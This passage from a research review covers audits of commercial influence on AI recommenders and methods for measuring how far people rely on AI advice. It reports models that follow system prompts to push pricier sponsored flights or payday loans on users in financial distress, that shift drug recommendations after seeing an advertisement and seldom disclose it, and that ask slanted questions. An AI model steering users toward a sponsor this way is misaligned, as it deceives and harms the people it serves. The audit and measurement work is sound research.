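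In a follow-up, the researchers asked three of the models to give a written reason for their choice. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the 1,560 responses they gave after seeing one, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated an average of 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other responses. The models also rated their confidence near the top of the scale. A patient reading such an answer would see a confident medical argument, usually with no sign that some of it came from the seller.

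More reassuringly, advertising did not clearly increase recommendations of supplements that lack good evidence (down 0.6 points) or of drugs that suited the patient less well or could be harmful (up 0.7 points). Small effects are still possible, but the advertisements mostly shifted recommendations from one acceptable treatment to another.

A check of medical appropriateness would therefore miss the shift. The share of answers consistent with clinical guidelines rose by 3.6 points when the models saw an advertisement, so an expert panel would have rated those answers slightly higher. If three drugs were equally acceptable for 100 patients, the models might recommend drug A to 35 of them without an advertisement and to 48 with one. The panel would find nothing wrong with any of the 48 recommendations, but 13 of those patients would have been recommended a different drug without the advertisement,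 and the drugs may differ in price or side effects.

The models may have shifted toward the advertised drug because the advertisement described its benefits, which gave them some reason to choose it. The researchers did not rule this out, because they did not test whether the same description would have had the same effect without the advertising label. The rise in guideline-consistent answers lends this explanation some support. A further audit could use the same text without the label, and an equally long text about a rival drug. If the models moved toward whichever drug they had just read about, the information would explain the shift, but the shift would still be steering whenever a seller decided which drug they read about.

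### Instructions to favour a sponsor

A company that runs a chatbot can put its wishes in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, instead of placing an advertisement next to the question. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated experiments on such instructions that Wu and colleagues had published earlier that year. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative.

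In the flight experiment, the model plays a booking assistant for a site that has a sponsorship agreement with three airlines, picked at random. A user wants to fly to Mumbai and has two options with comparable schedules. The sponsored flight costs $1,200 to $1,500, and the other costs $500 to $700. Maier and colleagues ran this on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the two OpenAI models from the original study that they could still access. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%.

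The replication did not include a run without a sponsor, so these rates cannot be compared with how often the models recommend the more expensive flight when no sponsor is involved. Price has to serve as the baseline instead, on the assumption that few travellers would want to pay double for a comparable flight. That assumption is reasonable, but a run without a sponsor would have been easy to add.

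The researchers told GPT-3.5 that the site earned 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare, and that the user had between $500 and $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by no more than five points in either direction, but the rate rose from 10–15% for the poorest user to 88–93% for the richest. The model seems to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors when the user could afford it, largely regardless of how much the site would earn. A tester who varied only the commission would have found almost no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the recommender was objective.

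In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight that was not sponsored. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those. The harshest test had a user in financial distress and a system prompt telling the model to promote payday lenders. By the researchers' count, the OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on keywords, including "payday loan", so a reply warning against such loans would also have counted. The researchers inspected 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%, but even if all 30 were counted correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

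Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's message and ran the flight experiment again:

| Added request | Sponsored, open-weight models | Sponsored, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

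Each trial ran with and without the request for a table, so the request's effect can also be tested in pairs. In 465 of 1,000 pairs from the open-weight models, the model made a sponsored recommendation only without the request, and in six it made one only with the request. McNemar's test gives a statistic of (465 − 6)² / 471, or about 447, which is far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

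The title *Just Ask for a Table* gives the table too much credit. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone brought the open-weight models down to 2.4%. A table was not tested without it. The advice also works only for travellers who care only about price and already suspect the assistant. It would be hard to apply in medicine, where patients usually can't state the rule for choosing the right drug.

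The site's owner could also change the instructions, but telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer still left its sponsored rate at 26%, down from 45%.

The replication also shows how fragile the measurements are. Because there are thousands of replies, researchers use another language model to classify them. On the same replies, the sponsored rate for the open-weight models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier. An early version of the code cut off one classifier's reasoning before it finished, which produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%. Another mistake let the classifier read the tested models' private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", so models that had told the user nothing appeared to have disclosed the sponsorship. The result for the table request was between 1.0% and 1.9% under every classifier, so it doesn't depend on which one is used.

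### Steering through questions and menus

All of these experiments looked for influence in the final recommendation. A shopping assistant can also steer users by choosing which questions to ask. Li (2026) demonstrated this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using invented shoppers with preferences fixed in advance.

Suppose two pairs of headphones, A and B, have similar prices and the same battery life. B is far more comfortable, and A is far better on a third feature. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One shopper cares mostly about comfort and answers "comfort." Another cares mostly about the third feature but truthfully gives the same answer, because comfort matters more to her than battery life. The two conversations are identical, so the recommender picks B both times. On Li's scale, B is worth 0.801 to the first shopper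 and A is worth 0.530. For the second shopper, B is worth 0.525 and A is worth 0.760.

In the experiment, one language model asked the question and a separate recommender chose a product. The recommender saw the products, the question and the answer, but was not told which product had a sponsor. Each product was the sponsored one in turn, so the 20 combinations of products and preferences gave 40 cases.

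When the question was neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. An unbiased assistant would do the same, because the shopper could afford neither product in a fifth of the cases, and the sponsor's product was better in half of the rest. The figure stayed at 40% when Li told the questioner that the platform would profit from one product but to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength but not the rival's. The choice became worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

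Replacing the language model with a simple statistical recommender produced the same 30-point rise, so the problem was in the information the recommender received. An auditor who tested the recommender alone would have found it objective. Li also had a language model judge 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the shopper had said, although five left the shopper clearly worse off. The model detected the problem only when it rated the questions themselves, marking all 20 as failing to cover the main trade-off.

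The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, all the products followed one template, and the harmful questions came from an explicit instruction to ask them. Li doesn't claim that any real platform does this, and the null result for the milder instruction suggests that a model won't necessarily do it just because someone mentions profit. But the experiment shows that in a paired audit, the tester must introduce the sponsor before the assistant's first question and let the whole conversation run.

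The list of options can steer too. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) asked four models whether they would prescribe the opioid hydrocodone to patients after surgery, and for how long. One version offered a choice of one week or four weeks, and the other added two weeks and "none of the above". Both versions used the same patients, and an expert had labelled one week as correct for all of them.

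| Model | Chose one week, two doses offered | Chose one week, four options offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% |

Agreement with the expert fell by 21 points on average. When the researchers supplied passages from clinical guidelines, the average fall was 14 points. With these passages, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini no longer lost any accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini lost 40 points. However, GPT-5.4 refused to prescribe more often when the same passages appeared in reverse order.

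People are also drawn to a middle option, so the models' behaviour is not especially strange. It may not always be a mistake either, because the dataset that supplied the expert label offered only one week or four, and experts might sometimes have chosen two weeks if they could. The test also used only ten underlying patients, each with eight names suggesting different races and genders, and ran each prompt once with the options in a fixed order.

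No sponsor took part in this audit, but someone has to write the menu of options, and a drug company that pays for prompts in medical software, as one did with Practice Fusion, would have an interest in what the menu includes. GPT-4.1-mini lengthened about a third of its one-week prescriptions when a two-week option was added, even though the addition looks harmless and even helpful. An auditor should therefore run the same cases with different menus and with the options in a different order.

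### Audits with test accounts

Outsiders usually can't edit a company's system prompt or turn off its advertising, but they can open accounts and behave like customers. The tester creates two accounts with the same location, settings and history, changes one thing in one of them, and sends the same request from both at the same moment. Some pairs should be left identical. If identical accounts get different answers in 15% of cases, a 17% rate between accounts that differ is very little evidence that the change had an effect.

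Qiu and Mei note that, as of May 2026, OpenAI was testing advertisements for some users of its free and cheapest paid plans and kept its other paid plans free of them. OpenAI also stated that advertisements did not influence ChatGPT's answers. An outsider could check this by putting the same questions to accounts on plans with and without advertisements. However, an ad-free plan may also come with a better model, so any difference in the answers could come from the model rather than the advertisements.

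These audits have to go through the website or app that customers use. Researchers often prefer an API, a connection that lets their software query the model directly, because it is faster and easier to control. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues against relying on APIs to audit product recommendations, since consumers don't normally shop that way. The study put 117 real shopping queries to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, to their APIs and to Google's AI Overviews, to test whether auditing an API can stand in for auditing what consumers use.

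A shop that ranks its own brand alongside its rivals' is harder to audit, because the tester can't make the shop stop owning the brand. The tester can instead compare the product's position with the position its quality would justify. Chatbots that recommend AI products present the same problem, since their makers sell some of those products. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites one audit of this kind, in which products linked to the chatbot's owner ranked about 0.2 positions higher than their benchmark scores justified. That is like moving up one place in one list out of five. But the result depends on the benchmark, because a fair ranking would look biased if the owner's product had a real advantage that the benchmark didn't measure.

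The same review found evidence of commercial preferences in hiring tools and in code generation, where models sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified. It identified only two relevant studies in consumer health. Neither demonstrated systematic steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out across the industry.

### Limits of the comparison

A paired audit can't isolate a preference that a model acquired in training, because the auditor can't switch that preference off. The models that Sato and colleagues tested favoured well-known drug brands even without an advertisement in the prompt, and there are no copies of those models trained without the web pages where the brands appear. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem, because they may all have learned the same preference, and Wanjek warns against taking their agreement as a sign of impartiality. *Curbside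 Chatbots* adds that, whatever the cause, a model that favours one company's brand becomes that company's "unwitting sales representative".

The tester can replace the brand names with neutral labels and see whether the choice changes. A change would show that the name mattered, but not that anyone had paid for it, and a model may still recognise a famous drug from its description. This test would also miss leanings that don't depend on brand names. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients, the chatbot was cautious about drugs and readily encouraged tests. Similarly, the 35.0% baseline in the drug advertisement experiment was measured without an advertisement, but it may still reflect preferences the models started with.

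The audited system may also differ from the one people use. Omar and colleagues put the advertisement inside the user's message and allowed one question per conversation. Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot placed advertisements below the answer. If the model never reads the advertisement, the advertisement cannot cause the 12.7-point shift. But promotional text can reach a model in other ways, such as when the model searches the web or an app adds background material to the user's question, and the experiment is more informative about those cases.

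Even audits of a model with the same name may test different systems. The results of Wu and colleagues imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. The figure was 45% in tests by Maier and colleagues, whose best guess is that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Audit results can therefore go out of date, and a company that cites one from two versions ago hasn't shown much about its current product.

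A recommender's advice can change without changing what people do, and Omar and colleagues did not measure prescriptions, patients' decisions or costs. If patients acted on only half of the recommendations, regardless of which drug was named, a 12.7-point shift in the advice would change what about six patients in 100 do. Salvi and colleagues' e-book readers chose more sponsored titles when a chatbot promoted them, so a chatbot's influence can extend to purchases. But a patient who wants a prescription drug, unlike someone choosing an e-book, also has to persuade a doctor.

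## Comparing users' decisions before and after the advice

To tell whether a recommendation changes people's decisions, and whether it changes the right ones, a tester needs to know what they would have decided without it. Testers usually find this out by asking people for their decision before they see the recommendation and again afterward.

### The two-step design

In a two-step test, the user decides alone, sees the recommendation and then decides again. Researchers call this the judge–advisor system, and they used it to study advice between people long before applying it to AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision both before and after the advice.

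*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and, to show they had read it, had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

A tester could take the same steps with an app that examines a photo of a mole and advises whether to see a doctor. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that without users' decisions before the advice, researchers can't tell whether users relied on it or would have made the same choice anyway.

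The confidence ratings are useful too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), after adjusting for whether either answer was right. Giving way when unsure is sensible if people are right more often when they feel sure. But the analysis was exploratory and had only 27 participants.

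### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a price or a dose, the tester can measure how far the user moved toward the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a patient guesses that a dental crown should cost $800, a chatbot says $1,200, and the patient settles on $1,100. The patient has moved $300 of the $400 between the first guess and the chatbot's figure, so the weight of advice is 300 / 400, or 0.75. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

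The user's final answer alone would be misleading. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that the final answer can be close to the advice either because the user moved a long way toward it or because the user started nearby. The weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

Weight of advice is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice. A patient who first guesses $1,190, hears $1,200 and settles on $1,220 has a weight of advice of 3, which reflects rounding more than trust. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the gap is less than five units, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This keeps the average stable, but it counts people who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

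The same paper also fits a single weight to all the decisions together, which gives large gaps much more influence. Suppose a user moves $50 toward advice that is $100 away, and $200 toward advice that is $1,000 away. The separate weights are 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.35, but the fitted weight is only 0.20 because it depends almost entirely on the larger gap. The average better describes the typical decision, while the fitted weight is closer to how far the user moves when a lot of money is at stake.

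An average can also hide differences between users. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the users adopted it completely and the other half ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether users should have followed the advice, since moving toward an inflated price counts the same as moving toward a fair one. A tester who knows the fair price can address this by comparing the weight users give to accurate advice with the weight they give to inaccurate advice.

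### Right and wrong choices

For choices with a right answer, the tester looks at cases where either the user's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. There are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | User follows the advice | User keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Mistake corrected | Mistake kept |
| Right | Wrong | Right answer abandoned | Right answer kept |

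Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on these outcomes in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions:

relative AI reliance = mistakes corrected / (mistakes corrected + mistakes kept)

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers abandoned)

A user with perfect judgement would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither ratio means much without the other.

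With more than two options, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and researchers differ over how to count these cases. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested language models' advice on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It counted following wrong advice as over-reliance even when the user's first answer was also wrong, on the grounds that the user would have learned more by working alone. Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes such cases, so two studies can both report relative self-reliance but measure it differently.

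### A thousand decisions

Suppose the mole app gives advice on 1,000 photos, and each user has to choose between seeing a doctor and leaving the mole alone. Before seeing the advice, the users' answers compare with the app's as follows:

| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 500 |
| Only the app right | 300 |
| Only the user right | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 |

The app is right in 80% of cases, and each user is right in 60% before seeing its advice. User A follows the app in 90% of disagreements, whichever side is right. User B also follows the app in 90% of disagreements where the app is right, but in only 30% of those where the app is wrong and the user is right. Neither user changes an answer that the app agrees with.

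| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Right answers abandoned | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **96%** | **90%** |
| **Right final decisions** | **78%** | **84%** |

User A accepts more of the advice than User B and makes worse decisions. User A would have done better by following the app every time. With the advice, User B does better than either the app or User B alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

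For both users, 600 of the acceptances are cases where the user had already reached the same answer as the app, so they don't measure deference. In 100 of these cases, the user and the app made the same mistake. If the cases were easier and the two agreed on 900 out of 1,000, a user who never deferred to the app would still have an acceptance rate of 90%.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two other measures, which exclude cases where the user and the AI initially agreed. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer. It is 90% for User A and 75% for User B. Accuracy with initial disagreement is 70% for A and 85% for B. The switch fraction alone wouldn't show who decides better, since switching is only good when the AI is right.

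von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, calculated the two ratios for 46 people in the UK, mostly without medical expertise, who used a disease-screening tool. Participants saw a fictitious patient's symptoms and had to choose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever. Each participant used two versions of the tool. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. They then selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each version, so that both appeared equally accurate.

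| | Balanced tool | Tool tilted toward dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

People were better at resisting the tilted tool's mistakes, but they also rejected most of its right answers. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the tool. That may be so, but participants also had good reason to doubt a dengue diagnosis, because the instructions stated that dengue was very rare and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases. The test patients came from invented data in which dengue was as common as a cold, so a participant who believed the instructions would have rejected the tool's dengue diagnoses and received a low score.

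### When following wrong advice was a good bet

The dengue case points to a general weakness of the two ratios, which score each decision by its outcome. A user who follows advice that is right nine times in ten will sometimes make a mistake by following it, and relative self-reliance counts that as a failure even though following the advice was the best choice available.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose an alternative. They define a user's reliance level only on disagreements:

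reliance level = P(final decision = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the user's first answer)

They then compare the user with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the AI's answer and the user's first answer, and knows how often each answer is right in similar cases. The *rational baseline* is the best score this decision-maker could get without looking at individual cases, by always following either the AI or the user's first answer. The *rational benchmark* is the decision-maker's expected score when choosing the answer more likely to be right in each case.

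In the mole example, the baseline is 80%. The benchmark depends on what the user can see. Suppose some of the photos in the 400 disagreements are blurred, and the app handles those badly:

| | App right | User right |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photos | 270 | 30 |
| Blurred photos | 30 | 70 |

The rational decision-maker follows the app on every sharp photo and the user's first answer on every blurred one. That gives 270 + 70 = 340 right decisions, which together with the 500 cases where both the user and the app were right comes to 84%. If User B follows the same rule, B has reached the benchmark. The 30 right answers B abandoned all involved sharp photos, and B could see nothing that distinguished them from the 270 on which the app was right, so B's relative self-reliance of 0.70 does not mean that B could have done better.

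User A falls six points short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, the tester calculates a third score, the best a rational decision-maker could get by following the AI as often as the user did.

User A follows the app in 360 of the 400 disagreements. A rational decision-maker who had to do the same would choose all 300 sharp photos and 60 of the blurred ones. That would give 270 right decisions on the sharp photos, 18 on the blurred photos where the decision-maker followed the app, and 28 on the other 40, for an overall score of 81.6%. The framework divides each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is four points here:

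reliance loss = (84 − 81.6) / 4 = 0.6

discrimination loss = (81.6 − 78) / 4 = 0.9

So User A follows the app somewhat too often, but loses more by following it on the wrong photos. Telling A how accurate the app is overall might fix the first problem. To fix the second, A needs to learn that the app is less accurate on blurred photos.

Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, mixes up these two problems. It can also lead to contradictory conclusions. User A does better with the app than alone but worse than the app alone, which suggests that A should follow it more. Yet most of A's wrong decisions on disagreements come from following the app when it was wrong, which suggests following it less. Following the app every time would raise A's score to 80%, even if A can't learn to tell the photos apart. If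 A can learn, following it less would raise the score to 84%.

Their other objection is that the ratios count every mistake equally. On average, a user loses very little by following the AI when it was slightly less likely to be right than they were, but a lot more when they were almost certainly right. The framework can account for this difference because it measures losses in points, money or whatever else is at stake in the decision.

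Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and their conclusions depended on distinguishing how often people followed the AI from whether they followed it on the right questions. Bansal and colleagues had found that people with AI help answered LSAT questions better than people or the AI alone, but that explaining the AI's answers didn't improve results further. They suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI slightly too often, but this hurt their performance very little, and much less than following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone.

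The framework makes strong assumptions. Users must have formed their own view and considered the AI's. If they copy the advice without thinking or never read it, the reliance level doesn't describe a choice between the two. The final decision must be either the user's original answer or the AI's, so the framework doesn't cover a patient who settles on a price in between. The tester must also know the right answer to each case and the value of each outcome.

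The benchmark is also hard to estimate. Every photo is unique, so a computer simulating the rational decision-maker could learn the answer to each one from the data. It would then be right in all 400 disagreements, and the benchmark would rise from 84% to 90%. User B would fall six points short with the same decisions. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark estimated this way as an upper bound, and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases, much as the example groups sharp and blurred photos. They based their main results on the upper bound and report that the lower bound supported the same conclusions. A tester who publishes only one bound should say which.

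### How deciding first changes the result

All of these measures use the user's first answer, but asking for it may change what the user does next. Someone who has had to commit to an answer may defend it even against good advice, but someone who has already thought about the case may more easily notice when the advice is wrong. Outside an experiment, most people see the recommendation before they have decided anything.

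The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed tested this directly. Fogliato and colleagues had asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that participants who predicted first came closer to the ideal level of reliance on the AI but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

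In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) found a much larger effect. He randomly divided 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three groups. For each of 12 scenarios describing a classroom problem, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and then answered again. Another saw the recommendation with the scenario, answered, reread everything and gave a final answer. The third never saw any recommendation. Half of the recommendations that each trainee in the two AI groups saw were deliberately misleading.

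In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, because the student's silence supposedly showed a lack of interest. The experts thought silence alone was too little evidence of that.

| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right final answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
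| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it before deciding did worse than the group with no AI, while those who decided first did about as well as that group. When the advice was good, both AI groups did better than the group with no AI and did not differ significantly from each other.

The two-step design can make users look more careful than they are, which is a serious problem for predicting ordinary use. Trainees copied misleading advice about a quarter of the time in the two-step version, but nearly half the time when they saw the advice first, as most users would.

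Yan's results don't show that every app should ask users to decide first, though, because half of his recommendations were wrong, far more than with a decent recommender. On his raw figures, deciding first gained 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lost one point when it was good. If the advice were right 90% of the time, the overall gain would be less than one point, and above 94% deciding first would do slight harm. These estimates are uncertain because the experiment could not rule out a larger loss with good advice. If the true loss were five points, deciding first would stop helping overall once the advice was right about 76% of the time. People might also react differently if misleading advice were rarer.

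The experiment has other weaknesses. Yan allocated the trainees himself with no separate concealment, did not publicly preregister the analysis and gave everyone the scenarios in the same order. Only the group that saw the advice first received a prompt to reread the scenario. If the prompt helped, the true effect of deciding first would be larger than reported. Trainee teachers choosing lesson plans also differ from patients choosing treatments, though both have to weigh a fluent argument against evidence they only partly understand.

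The order in which people see information affects its influence in shopping as well. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people the Amazon descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently found the reviews more helpful, even though the summary sometimes had more effect on their product ratings. A tester who shows the reviews first would therefore underestimate the summary's influence on a page that puts the summary at the top.

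Repeated advice can also affect the supposedly independent answers. As von Felten and colleagues' participants worked through patients with the dengue-heavy tool, they became more likely to choose dengue in their first answers, before seeing any advice on the patient in question. With the balanced tool, they became less likely to choose it. A participant who has learned the tool's tendency may agree with it from the start. The two ratios leave out such cases, so the measured reliance does not reflect the tool's increased influence.

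One way to avoid this is to collect all the first answers before showing any advice. Guo and colleagues describe such a design, in which participants judge 20 cases alone and then judge the same 20 with the AI's help. In their example, participants earn money only for right answers in the second round, which gives them little reason to try hard in the first. Paying for right answers in both rounds would be better, because careless first answers would make the advice look more helpful than it is.

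### A group that never sees the advice

The more complete remedy is to have some users decide without advice and show the others the advice without first asking for their answer. The tester randomly assigns users to two groups. One group sees the recommendation immediately, as it would appear in the real product. The other gets the same cases, background information and time, but no recommendation. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' decisions beyond random variation comes from the recommendation.

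Applied to the mole app, the comparison would give these results, if users behave as before:

| Share of right decisions | No advice | Users like A | Users like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 photos | 60% | 78% | 84% |
| The 800 on which the app is right | 62.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| The 200 on which the app is wrong | 50% | 5% | 35% |

In the top row, the app appears to help everyone. The bottom row shows that, on photos the app gets wrong, half the people without advice decide correctly, but only one in 20 users like A does. Splitting the results this way requires a reference standard for every case.

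Comparing separate groups shows only the net effect. Among users like A, 500 of the 800 decisions with right advice would have been correct anyway, and 770 are correct with the app. The app may have corrected 270 mistakes and done no harm, or it may have corrected all 300 and led 30 people who were already right to change their minds, perhaps because its explanation confused them. A tester can distinguish these cases with the two-step design, which records each person's answer before and after the advice. The two ratios also depend on these individual changes, so a tester can't calculate them from separate groups.

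A large enough study can therefore use three groups: one that never sees the advice, one that sees it immediately, and one that decides before seeing it. The difference between the last two shows how much asking for a first answer changes people's behaviour. The group without advice should also answer twice, as Yan's did, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a question again. If 5% of that group switch answers, a tester shouldn't attribute every switch in the other groups to the recommender.

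The tester also needs to decide what counts as "no advice", because a patient without a chatbot may search the web or ring a friend. If the tester allows both, the comparison shows whether the chatbot improves on what people would otherwise do. This is usually more useful to know than whether the chatbot is better than nothing, which is what the comparison shows if the tester forbids them.

A separate comparison group is especially helpful for testing chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that the two-step design fits conversations poorly because it needs a clear line between the user's contribution and the AI's. In a long chat about back pain, the user may adopt the chatbot's framing of the problem well before it recommends anything. The chatbot may also argue for both surgery and physiotherapy without choosing, which leaves no single piece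 of advice to accept or reject. The paper suggests tracking the user's position from turn to turn, or measuring how much of the chatbot's text ends up in what the user writes. These methods help show when the chatbot influenced the user. To measure the conversation's overall effect, a tester can compare the final decisions of a group that had the whole conversation with those of a group that never had it.

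## Planting wrong recommendations

When a recommendation is right, users who check it and users who follow it blindly both end up accepting it. They differ only when it is wrong, because those who check may notice the mistake. But a good recommender makes few mistakes, and many of those come from hard cases that would fool a careful person too. Testers therefore often write wrong recommendations themselves, mix them with right ones and count how many of each people accept.

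### Building the test

A careful user must be able to catch the planted errors. If a shopper says she needs a laptop with an HDMI port and the assistant recommends one without it, she will see the problem if she reads the specifications on the same page. If the assistant instead exaggerates how well the battery will hold up after three years, she has nothing to check the claim against, so her acceptance is little evidence of how carefully she considered the advice.

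Medical errors are often of the second kind. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* includes a question from the telemedicine site HealthTap about whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. Most patients would find nothing suspicious in the AI's answer, which was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

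A tester can measure how easy the planted errors are to catch by showing them to a separate group, telling them that some of the advice is wrong, and paying them for each error they find. If 80% of this group catch an error but only 40% of unwarned users do, then about half of the unwarned users who could have caught it probably weren't looking. If only 20% catch it even with a warning, the error is too hard to spot for the test to show much about deference.

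The planted errors should also differ in direction, because if every one recommends an unneeded drug, a user who dislikes drugs will look vigilant. Some should leave out something the user needs, since people can also defer to an AI when it fails to mention something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed them. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. For a patient, the equivalent would be a chatbot that discusses a headache at length and never mentions going to the hospital.

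Each case should come with right advice for half the participants and wrong advice for the other half. Otherwise, people may reject the wrong advice more often because it came with easier cases. The order should be random too, because users are more trusting when an error follows ten good recommendations than when it comes at the start.

The hardest choice is how much of the advice to make wrong. If a real recommender is wrong 5% of the time and each participant judges 20 cases, each will see one error, so collecting 400 decisions on wrong advice takes 400 participants. If half the advice is wrong, 40 participants are enough. Most researchers accept an unrealistic error rate so they can recruit fewer people, but that error rate affects how participants behave.

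### Judgement and readiness to say yes

Suppose three people take the same test:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Chloe | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Ben rejects 70% of the wrong advice and Ana only 30%, but Ben also rejects 40% of the right advice. He is about as good as Ana at telling right advice from wrong. He rejects more of the wrong advice because he rejects advice more often in general.

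The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed to study how well radar operators could tell a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, forming two bell curves of equal width. The user accepts whatever makes an impression above some threshold. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and *response bias* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

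d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

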